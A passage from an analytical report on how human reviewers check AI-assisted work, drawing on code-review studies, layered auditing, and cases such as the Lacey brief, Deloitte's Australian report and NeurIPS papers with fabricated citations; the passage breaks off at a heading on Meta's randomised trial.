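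The comments hardly changed. Yu and colleagues measured how varied the wording was, how much information it carried, how often comments mentioned specific pieces of code, and whether they asked for action. None of these declined with experience, and comments stayed at about 17 or 18 words. But these measures leave out reviewers who approved a change without commenting, so silent approvals could have become more common while the quality of the remaining comments stayed the same.

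Approval of human-written changes showed no such trend over the same months, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The increase also remained after adjusting for the date and the size of the change. The most obvious explanation other than laxer reviewing is that the code got better, which Yu and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The AI agents may have improved, or the developers using them may have learned which tasks to give them. Fewer rounds of revision could also raise the rate, because each rejection counts as a separate review. A change that is rejected twice and then approved produces only one approval in three reviews. Counting the faults found after merging would be a much better test, but the data did not include them.

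Other evidence suggests that human oversight of AI-written code has grown. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged AI-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Some of the fall may reflect a changing mix of projects, if more careful ones started using AI agents later.

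These findings contradict the rise in approvals less directly than they seem to, because a project can make sure that somebody looks at every change while each person looks less carefully. The periods studied also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when many projects were still merging AI-written code unread.

For 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues warn that both choices are defensible. Counting the developer as the author seems more useful for catching errors, because a developer who misunderstood the task when instructing the AI is likely to misunderstand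 it again when reading the result.

### Fewer comments on each line

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared public AI research repositories from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. About 80% of changes with no detectable AI use had a human reviewer other than the author, the same as before AI agents. The rate was about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. It therefore probably had more to do with who sent the changes, and how many, than with how reviewers treated AI-written code.

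Human review rates fell clearly only for accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but later less than 30%. Part of that drop came from a change in which repositories were active. Among repositories active throughout, the rate was typically about 40%.

Human comments fell much more widely. For every 1,000 lines changed, reviewers in 2026 wrote about half as many comments as in early 2024. By June the rate was 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. Trust in AI authors can't easily explain the drop, because the rate also fell for changes with no sign of AI. However, some of those changes probably contained AI-written code that the researchers could not detect.

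A simpler explanation is that reviewers had more code to review. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46% of the old rate, that contributor would still receive about 30% more comments. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading their effort over far more code. AI reviewers may also have made some of the small comments that people used to make. In either case, each line gets less human attention, but giving reviewers more time would help only if they are short of it.

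### An experiment with ChatGPT's reviews

Project records can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which faults were there to find. In an experiment, researchers can plant the faults themselves, as Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Their 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews of small programs. Some started from scratch, while others received a review by GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and could keep, edit or delete its comments.

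Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted errors, but the ChatGPT reviews already listed 42% of them on average. If the developers had also found half of the errors ChatGPT missed, they would have ended up with about 71%. To reach 50%, they needed to find only about one in seven of those errors. This estimate is approximate because it mixes averages with medians, and the errors ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

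Attention also seems to have played a part, judging by where the developers looked. Those who worked from scratch commented on 484 different lines, while those given ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly in the places it had pointed out. The developers with ChatGPT's review didn't save any time. They took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who worked from scratch, though the difference was not statistically significant. So, like the people inspecting circuit boards after a robot, they don't seem to have missed errors because they were rushing. They reported more problems overall (11.8 against 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor.

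The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues say it may have lacked the statistical power to detect real differences. Under their model, ChatGPT's review could have either halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted error. Comments also don't always narrow a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 85 participants in which seeing existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

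GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the 42% is a poor guide to how much an AI reviewer would contribute now. A third set of reviews in the experiment gives some idea of what a better tool might do. For these, developers received a review that listed every planted error. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as automatic. The developers kept nearly all of it and usually reported every planted error, but they took as long as the group with ChatGPT's review.

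A repeat with a current model should therefore count how many of the model's misses people catch, as well as the total. A current model would probably still miss many defects, since the best systems in the CR-Bench-v2 test earlier in 2026 missed about two thirds of the known ones.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own, though they accept that this would not save time.

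### What reviewers leave to the AI

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, which followed interviews with 24 others. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as whether the design makes sense and whether the change does what its author intended, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said they could make this shift because AI reviewers now dealt with the smaller faults.

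That division of work is sensible if the AI catches the smaller faults. But 54% of developers said that AI comments missed some important problems at least half of the time, and 46% worried just as often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

Both can be true, since in several of the laboratory experiments people with an automated aid did better overall but missed more of what the aid had missed. Still, the developers were giving impressions of their own work, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Torka and colleagues' review of teamwork studies also found that people are poor judges of their own effort.

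The survey also strongly supports the overload explanation. Sixty percent of developers said oversized changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become less common. Similarly, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly, while 13% felt less. Nearly half said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Those who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up, perhaps because the busiest people had the most reason to try it.

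Developers often say the same in public. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog articles and online discussions about code review, and a common complaint was that reviewers with too many AI-written changes skim them. Others worried about ownership, including one who wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Such posts help identify possible problems but can't show how common those problems are, because people with strong opinions post more.

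In a few interviews, developers described something closer to diffusion of responsibility. One avoided running AI reviews on colleagues' changes because whoever ran one would have to verify everything the AI said. If the company's bot posted the comments, checking them was someone else's job. Another described authors who send out whatever the AI agent produced and expect reviewers to catch the problems. A third had noticed the opposite problem, in which authors see AI comments and conclude that no human has reviewed the change.

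AI comments often seem to go unanswered, since 45% of survey respondents said that authors did not engage with them at least half of the time. The author may have read the comment and rightly dismissed it, or the author and the reviewer may each have left it to the other. The record looks the same in both cases. Newman and colleagues also found that some of the interviewees' complaints did not hold more widely. Survey respondents did not report a clear increase in mistakes that authors should have caught themselves, and they felt that authors disrespected their time less often than before. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so they may have seen the worst cases.

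## Shared and layered checking in financial auditing

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious misstatements. Its staff record each test in a working paper, which shows who prepared and reviewed it. This is a clearer record than most code review leaves. Researchers can also plant errors in working papers and ask professional auditors to find them, so studies of auditing provide some of the evidence that project records can't.

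### How an audit file moves up the firm

A junior auditor might compare a sample of invoices with delivery notes to confirm that the sales took place. A senior reviews the working paper in detail, and a manager then reviews the file and its conclusions. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, decides what opinion to give and signs it. This is unblinded sequential checking. Bamber and Ramsay report in *Research Summary 13* (2001) that managers spend more than half of their working time on reviews.

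In many audits, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team also examines the main judgements before the firm issues its report. Journal of Accountancy's *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises* warns that this reviewer may find major deficiencies days before the deadline and refuse to approve the report.

Such reviewers are more independent in some firms than in others. In *Framing Effects and Output Interference in a Concurring Partner Review Context*, Johnstone, Biggs and Bedard describe two versions of the role in American firms. In some firms, the second partner routinely discussed major decisions with the engagement partner from planning onwards. In others, the second partner examined the key judgements and checked that nobody had overlooked anything. A partner who helped make a decision is probably more likely to share the engagement partner's mistakes,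 but can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it.

### Do preparers rely on the reviewer?

*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises several experiments in which auditors did better work when they expected a review than when they did not. The analyst in the report example may have responded in the opposite way, leaving a doubtful citation in because three readers were still to come.

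This fits laboratory research on loafing, in which people worked harder when somebody could evaluate their individual contribution. An audit reviewer judges the junior as well as the working paper. However, the audit experiments compared a review with no review, so they don't show whether a junior who expects three reviewers works less carefully than one who expects only one.

Preparers may also focus on whatever the reviewer is likely to notice. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailor their working papers to the reviewer's preferences. The auditors were less aware that their own juniors did the same for them. A manager who always asks about arithmetic may therefore receive files with excellent arithmetic and overestimate the quality of the rest.

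Reviewers also depend on the evidence the preparer collected. The International Federation of Accountants describes research on junior auditors who have to question much more experienced client staff. This gap in experience reduced the amount and quality of the evidence they gathered, and the results suggest that later review may not make up for this. A reviewer who can see a wrong total in a working paper may not notice that the junior never asked an important question.

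### What reviewers catch

Gold and colleagues report that reviewers rarely find more than half of the seeded errors, even in highly simplified experiments. Specialists in the client's industry did better in one experiment, catching 75% of errors common in that industry. Reviewers may not realise how much they miss, as *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that they were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers.

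Seniors are better than managers at finding mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a number copied incorrectly, while managers are better at finding conceptual errors, such as misreading a test result that called for more work. Bamber and Ramsay tested the professional literature's advice at the time, which was to have each rank look only for the errors it is good at finding. They gave hypothetical working papers to 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm. Both ranks took longer and made more mistakes when they looked for only one type of error than when they looked for everything.

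When reviewers specialise, each error also gets only one check. Suppose a senior catches 60% of mechanical errors and 40% of conceptual ones, while a manager catches 40% of mechanical errors and 60% of conceptual ones. If each looks only for the type they catch more often, the team catches 60% of both types. If both look for everything and miss errors independently, the team catches 76% of both. A firm can still make one person answerable for each type of error, as long as it doesn't tell the others to ignore errors of that type.

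### Trusting work that somebody has signed

A reviewer normally sees the preparer's conclusion before reaching their own, but does not always follow it. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes an experiment by Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman with 119 audit managers. The preparer's judgement did not significantly influence managers who knew nothing about the preparer's personal feelings, but managers who learned of those feelings relied on it more, even though they had reason to suspect bias. Warning reviewers that a source is unreliable may therefore make them rely on it more.

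Auditors also tend to accept answers that are already filled in. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, audit staff assessed risks less accurately when their working papers came with the previous year's answers. The researchers suggest that staff keep these answers because they treat the firm's format as authoritative, expect to regret a mistake less if they left an answer alone, and save mental effort. An AI tool that drafts a working paper could have the same effect, although its answers would be about the current year.

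A signature may not even mean that somebody did the work. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, an old survey of 409 staff at the eight largest firms of the time, asked how often they signed off steps too early. Most (85%) said rarely or never, but about one in seven did it more often. Seniors, who review the juniors' work, were the most likely to do it. The usual reasons were that the step seemed unnecessary or that time was short. Neither reason involves relying on a colleague, but the next reviewer sees the same signature whether or not the work was done.

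Gold and colleagues studied what happens when an auditor finds a mistake after the detailed review, when finding errors is no longer anyone's assigned task. More than 190 auditors from six German firms considered an error that could mean the client's accounts were seriously wrong. They were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, but only for mechanical errors. The difference appeared in an office that blamed people for mistakes but not in one that treated mistakes as something to learn from.

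Diffusion of responsibility could explain some of the reluctance, since people can easily see a colleague's error as the colleague's problem. But it doesn't explain why the reluctance disappeared in the more tolerant office. Gold and colleagues' explanation, that people dislike informing on each other, fits that result better.

### Two firms and one opinion

In a joint audit, two separate firms share the work and sign a single opinion. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR, 2021) describes this as a "two sets of eyes" approach and notes that the firms may also review each other's work. Only the parts that both firms examine get a second check.

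According to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (Jemaa, Jeppesen and M'hirsi, 2023), joint audits appeared in France and Denmark in the 1930s to make auditors more competent and more independent. France has required them for listed companies since 1966, while Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005. Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam explore joint audits as a way to reduce bias, because a second firm may question assumptions that the first has stopped noticing.

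Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, used a theoretical model to show how a second firm could make an audit worse. When a big firm and a small firm audit a company together, one can free-ride on the other's work, as in Holmstrom's model of teams. Their evidence can then be a less reliable guide to whether the accounts are right than the evidence a single big firm would have collected. The argument depends on pairing unequal firms, so it does not apply to every joint audit.

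In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019) tested how joint audits affect individual auditors. They asked 47 audit seniors and partners from one of the four largest firms to judge whether a company could reasonably claim it would stay in business. Some were working in a joint audit, some expected a review within their own firm, and some expected no review.

The joint auditors were the least sceptical of the company's claim, and significantly less sceptical than those who expected an internal review. However, all three groups felt about equally accountable, and the researchers found no difference in how they approached the judgement, which counts against a simple loss of responsibility as the explanation. The groups were small, and 14 participants failed questions that checked whether they had understood their situation, although excluding them did not change the pattern. The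 largest firms have generally opposed joint audits, so auditors from smaller firms might respond differently.

### The evidence from Denmark and France

Nobody can count the errors an audit missed, so most studies of real joint audits look for signs of manipulation in the published accounts. Profit differs from cash flow because accountants record some income and costs before or after money changes hands. These differences are called accruals, and managers have some freedom in estimating them, for example when they judge how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from figures such as sales and assets, and call the rest abnormal. Large abnormal accruals may mean managers distorted the profit and the auditor allowed it.

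This evidence is indirect. A fast-growing company can have unusual accruals without any manipulation, and an honest mistake may leave accruals looking normal. The published accounts also don't show whether an auditor corrected an error or there was none to correct.

From 2005, listed companies in Denmark could choose one auditor instead of two, which allows a comparison over time. Researchers found that, among non-financial listed companies between 2002 and 2010, joint audits cost more but had no significant link with abnormal accruals. Denmark has few listed companies, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Companies that kept two auditors after 2005 did so by choice and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

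*From joint to single audits* surveyed the finance directors of Danish companies. Most thought that an audit by one of the four largest firms alone was of the same quality as a joint audit involving one or two of those firms. Finance directors see how hard the auditors question them, but they don't know about errors that everybody missed.

France has required joint audits for so long that researchers have to compare French companies with foreign ones. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* compared large European companies between 2009 and 2016, using abnormal accruals and whether companies reached certain profit targets. French companies also differ from their neighbours in other ways, so it is hard to attribute any gap to joint audits. Hoos and colleagues conclude that research of this kind, as a whole, does not support the claim that joint audits improve quality. The research also doesn't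 establish that the second firm adds nothing.

### Automated tools that nobody had evaluated

The Financial Reporting Council regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, such as software that searches all of a company's transactions for unusual patterns. Every firm tested its tools before using them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes.

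Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in their approval documents, while others said they covered these in training or guidance. Two firms required a British owner for tools developed by their international networks. This owner is responsible for the tool's approval and upkeep, which is different from being responsible for the errors it misses in a particular audit.

The firms described their procedures in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar help, so their monitoring may have improved since. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the newer tools. In one of its examples, an AI tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a complete summary of the contracts and doesn't look for other obligations. The colleague in the report example made a similar mistake about the references.

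In another example in the guidance, the imaginary firm uses a tool to summarise the minutes of board meetings, but still requires an auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. This protects against omissions only if auditors read the minutes closely after seeing the summary, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that some may not. The FRC also says that it can be useful to have a second AI model review the first one's work, or to ask the same model again with different instructions. Leading models' errors are highly correlated, so these reviews would probably add much less than an independent check.

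The FRC guidance tells auditors to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, a critic named Clark complains that the guidance says far less about this bias than about process and compliance. Explaining the bias may not be enough, since doing so did not help people in Skitka's flight simulator notice what the automated aid had missed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can become a formality.

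Studies of auditors who use AI mostly measure opinions or reliance. *Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence* surveyed staff at one of the largest firms in Germany about a tool that matches management reports with legal disclosure requirements. The staff said it made their work faster and more effective, but helped less with complex qualitative problems. According to the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing*, the tool also lets team members allocate tasks and review each other's work, so it comes close to combining AI with several human checkers. But the survey did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

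Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on how readily auditors rely on AI-supported advice from specialists. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. The experiments concern individual auditors and do not address how a senior and a manager behave when both know that an AI has checked the file.

Clients' opinions are not much better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports that half of the finance leaders in an American survey thought AI had improved their latest audit. None of these studies compares the errors that the same layers of human reviewers catch with and without an AI tool.

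### Separate employers and a named partner

Most teams of office reviewers work for one employer, but auditing also uses checkers from outside the firm, whose incentives matter as well as their independence. Joint auditors have different employers but share responsibility for one opinion, so each can still gain by leaving work to the other. A regulator's inspector has no such incentive, and may also affect how hard the auditors work. In an experiment, experienced auditors reduced their effort in the year before they had to hand a client over to another partner, but a high risk of inspection by the American regulator offset this reduction.

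American rules also require firms to disclose the name of the partner in charge of an audit. In an experiment by Lambert, Luippold and Stefaniak, a company had to correct its published accounts. People were less willing to invest in a second company if the same named partner had audited both than if the two companies shared only an audit firm and an industry. A partner's past failures can make other clients less attractive to investors, which gives the partner a personal reason to prevent errors. The experiment did not test whether partners check more carefully as a result.

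Using AI does not transfer this responsibility to the tool. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* says that accountability remains with professional accountants under both the FRC's guidance and a draft ethical statement from the profession. A partner who signs an opinion based partly on an AI tool's work therefore needs to know which errors the tool misses. When the FRC reviewed the six largest firms, their monitoring could not have shown the partner how much the tools improved or harmed the audits.

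## Cases in which several people and an AI all let an error through

Experiments and project records rarely show what one checker believed about another. Some organisations have had to explain this publicly, after an AI-generated error got past several people and a court or government published the letters and sworn statements. In these cases the AI tool helped write the text. None of the accounts describes an AI that checked the finished work and missed the error, so they are better evidence about the people in such teams than about the AI.

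### A brief that two law firms filed unchecked

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a lawsuit against her insurer, State Farm. The two sides disagreed about which documents State Farm could withhold, so the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the dispute. In April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs. Lacey's ten-page brief contained 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The federal court for central California (C.D. Cal., 2025) published Wilner's order along with sworn statements from three of the lawyers.

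Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial when he drafted an outline with Google Gemini and two legal AI tools. He e-mailed it to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates without mentioning the AI or asking anyone to check the citations. The three lawyers later described what they had done and assumed.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he assumed about the citations |
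|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Wrote the outline; his firm finalised and filed the brief | The people drafting the brief would check them |
| Vahedy | Wrote the draft | Copeland's firm had already checked those in the outline |
| Keech | Gave high-level comments on the draft | Somebody would check them before filing |

These assumptions were circular. Copeland relied on the people drafting the brief, Vahedy relied on Copeland, and Keech relied on whoever would file it, which was Copeland's firm. Any of them could have discovered the problem by asking one question. Vahedy looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones he thought a colleague had covered, which looks more like diffusion of responsibility than loafing.

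On the day the lawyers filed the brief, Wilner looked up some of its cases and could not find one of them, or a long quotation attributed to another. He e-mailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. Two hours later they filed a new version that corrected those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors, including another nonexistent case. Keech recalled being confident that the problems were mostly limited to those Wilner had identified. Wilner's queries seem to have drawn attention to two places and made the rest look safe, as the robot's marks did in the circuit-board experiment.

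Wilner next ordered Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy all did so, and within three days they had listed the remaining errors. Even these checks were not independent, because Copeland compared his findings with his colleagues'. The three lists are nearly identical, and all give page 477 for a passage that Wilner had found on page 483.

Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He thought the worst part was perhaps that they had resubmitted the brief without fixing it or disclosing that they had used AI. He struck out Lacey's briefs on the issue, refused her request for the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. Most of this covered his own fees, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs.

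K&L Gates had argued that it had not signed or filed the brief and had no reason to doubt a trusted partner firm. Ellis George had argued that Copeland expected the drafters to check his citations. Wilner made both firms liable for the whole sum, but he called the affair "a collective debacle" and punished no individual. Lacey did not have to pay, but she lost her request for the documents through no fault of her own.

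The lawyers wrote their statements after Wilner threatened sanctions, when an honest misunderstanding was probably the best explanation they could offer. But the three accounts were consistent, each lawyer apologised for not catching the errors, and Wilner saw no reason to doubt them.

### Two court orders that skipped review

That summer, two federal judges also issued documents containing AI-assisted errors. Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, released an opinion in a securities case on 30 June 2025. The defence lawyers pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) later told the office that administers the federal courts that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had a policy against this but had only communicated it orally.

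Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. MeriTalk reports that the order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and referred to statements by four people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

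Both judges write that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. These two drafts skipped that process because someone posted an early version of each to the court's public record. The errors therefore can't be explained by the planned reviewers checking less carefully than they would have alone.

Skipping review entirely is a common-mode error, so adding reviewers does little to prevent it. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 70% of errors, so that 2.7% escape. If the judge's staff also post one draft in fifty without any review, about 4.6% of errors escape, and adding reviewers cannot bring that below 2%. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently. That rule would not have stopped this order unless someone had to confirm that the review had happened before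 posting the order. He also now requires staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft, which might have helped more because missing printouts are easy to notice.

Neither judge says who posted the draft or what that person believed. Whoever posted it may have thought a colleague had finished the review, which would make these cases examples of a mistaken assumption too. The two letters are also not fully independent accounts, because the judges wrote them a day apart, in reply to questions from the same senator, and describe the normal review and the mistake in almost the same sentences.

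### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that applies rules to people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited several books and articles that do not exist.

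Deloitte (2025) described the cause of the errors in a September letter to Australia's Department of Finance. Near the end of the project, its team gave AI tools a list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete and format the citations. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Team members had been trained to check AI output against the sources. According to the letter, they reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

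The client, the employment department (DEWR), had also looked at the footnotes. E-mails it released (DEWR, 2025) include a list of twelve formatting problems that one of its officials sent to Deloitte three days before the final report. Nine were broken web links, including one in footnote 47, and the other three concerned page numbers. In the final report, footnote 48 cites a book that its supposed author never wrote. The invented book was probably already in the draft, because the footnotes on the official's list match those in the final report. Its citation had no link, so checking for broken links would not have exposed it.

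Like the AI tool's check of reference 41 in the report example, the official's check covered the form of the footnotes and could have led a later reader to think the sources were sound. There is no evidence that anyone at Deloitte drew that conclusion. The department may also have had good reason to leave checking the sources to Deloitte. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw (2025) later wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from the firm.

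A welfare academic noticed the invented works, and a journalist asked the department about them on 22 August. The same day, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist reported that a quotation attributed to a judge did not appear in the court's orders. Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review, which found errors in the body of the report, in its summary of that court case. Like Lacey's lawyers, Deloitte had at first underestimated the extent of the errors beyond those an outsider had pointed out.

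Some of the corrected citations are to real works but may not support the text that cites them. For one sentence, Deloitte replaced an invented article about the social security system with a real one by the same author about the office of Australia's information commissioner, and added another paper on regulation. Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and complained that the firm had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded the money. In October its chief executive sent the department a letter of apology, which accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the September letter, which described a review in line with the firm's policies.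 The team may have reviewed the citations less thoroughly than the policies required, or a more senior reviewer may have skipped a later check. The letters do not show which was the main failure.

### Invented references in conference papers

At least three reviewers assess each paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 invented citations in papers that had passed this review. They examined 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found the citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Fortune (2026) gives the number of affected papers as at least 53. Both counts are about 1% of the papers.

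Shmatko and colleagues' company, GPTZero, sells software for detecting AI-generated text and used its own tool for this search, so it had a commercial reason to find and publicise many invented citations. But anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so the company would have risked embarrassment by exaggerating. It is harder to prove that an AI invented a citation than that a careless author garbled a real one. The count may also be too low if the tool missed some.

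We know much less about what people believed in these cases than in Lacey's. Most of the papers presumably had several authors, and co-authors may well have assumed that whoever compiled the references had checked them, but nobody has published statements from these co-authors. Reviewers mainly judge whether the research is sound and new, so three of them provide very little redundancy in checking the references. Even if each of the three opened two of a paper's forty references at random, the chance that at least one of them opened a particular invented reference would be only 14%.

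Reviewers may also have thought it reasonable not to check the references. If submitted papers contained invented references about as often as accepted ones, a reviewer who handled five papers a year would see one about every twenty years. A reviewer who checked every reference would nearly always find nothing wrong, and would have less time to assess the research itself.

### What people assumed, skipped or were never asked to do

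The published documents for only one of the five cases support the description that everyone thought somebody else had checked, although people could easily say the same of all five.

| Case | Did people assume someone else had checked? | Did someone skip a planned check? | Was the check nobody's task? | Who noticed the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey's brief | Yes | Unclear | Apparently | The special master |
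| Neals's opinion | Unknown | Yes | No | Defence lawyers |
| Wingate's order | Unknown | Yes | No | The defendants |
| Deloitte's report | Possibly, at the department | Partly | No | A welfare academic |
| NeurIPS papers | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, among reviewers | A detection company |

In Lacey's case, each lawyer could believe that a colleague had checked the outline because the team had never agreed who would do it. Copeland accepted responsibility for the failure "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not", so even afterwards it was unclear whose job it had been. If the firms had given Vahedy the task, he would probably have caught the false citations, since he was already looking up the cases he had found himself.

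Making one named person responsible would have made less difference in the other cases. Neals and Wingate already had a review process, but the drafts bypassed it. At Deloitte, people checked the AI's output, and those who missed the invented sources might have missed them just as easily if they had been named as responsible. NeurIPS could ask one reviewer to check the references, but the problem is so rare that using software to look up every citation seems a better use of effort.

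In all five cases, someone outside the group that had produced and approved the work found the errors. The defence lawyers had a strong incentive to find mistakes, and the academic probably knew the literature. Wilner had neither advantage, but he found the arguments in the brief persuasive or at least intriguing and looked up the cases to learn more. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in a judicial order. It seems to have helped that he went to the sources himself and had no colleague's check to rely on.

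### Errors that never become cases

We can't learn from these cases whether several checkers work better than one. Suppose that 1,000 legal briefs each contain one false citation. Three people read each of 900 briefs and together miss 5% of the false citations, while a single person reads each of the other 100 and misses 30%. The teams let through 45 false citations and the lone readers 30. Most of the resulting scandals would involve several readers, even though a lone reader was six times as likely to miss a false citation. To compare the two arrangements, we would also need to know how many errors each caught, and people rarely publish those numbers.

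The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An outsider can show in a few minutes that a book does not exist, and a journalist can explain it in a sentence. To show that a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for, as with reference 41, somebody has to read the paper, and the conclusion may still be open to argument. Such errors could be far more common than invented sources and still almost never make the news. The organisations involved also wrote most of these accounts while facing sanctions, a senator's questions or a demand for a refund, so they had reason to describe their normal checks as thorough and the failure as an exception.

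Some checks worked even in the published cases. About two thirds of the citations in Lacey's brief were correct, and Vahedy had verified the ones he found himself. Deloitte's staff corrected some of the AI's errors before the report went out. We know about this work only because other errors got through and the people involved had to explain themselves.

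## Trials of naming one responsible reviewer

Naming one person to check the citations would probably have saved Lacey's brief, but one case can't show whether this usually helps. Software projects provide better evidence because they send thousands of review requests, some to one named person and others to several people or a whole team.

### Invitations that reviewers ignore

In open-source projects, the author of a change usually invites reviewers, who are free to ignore the invitation. For *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018), Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues studied 230,090 changes to four such projects. Depending on the project, 16% to 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who left neither a comment nor a score. Changes with more invited reviewers also had more who did not respond.

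| Project | Invitations per change | Changes with at least one non-responder | Invitations without a response | Changes with no response at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 3.6 | 66% | 41% | 13% |
| Qt | 3.1 | 47% | 23% | 2% |
| OpenStack | 4.3 | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| LibreOffice | 1.6 | 16% | 12% | 7% |

The number of people who don't respond would rise with the number of invitations even if other people's presence made no difference, so the rise alone doesn't show diffusion of responsibility. If everyone ignores a quarter of their invitations, inviting four people instead of two doubles the expected number of non-responders. Diffusion would also make each person less likely to respond as the group grew. The four projects show no sign of this, since authors in OpenStack sent the most invitations per change and had the smallest share ignored. But the projects differ in many other ways,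 so this is weak evidence against diffusion.

In three of the four projects, the best predictor of whether a reviewer would respond was how often they had responded before. Silence isn't always neglect, because a reviewer may open a change, see that a colleague has dealt with it, and move on. Naming one person seems most useful for the 1% to 13% of changes that get no response from anyone.

### Meta's randomised trial

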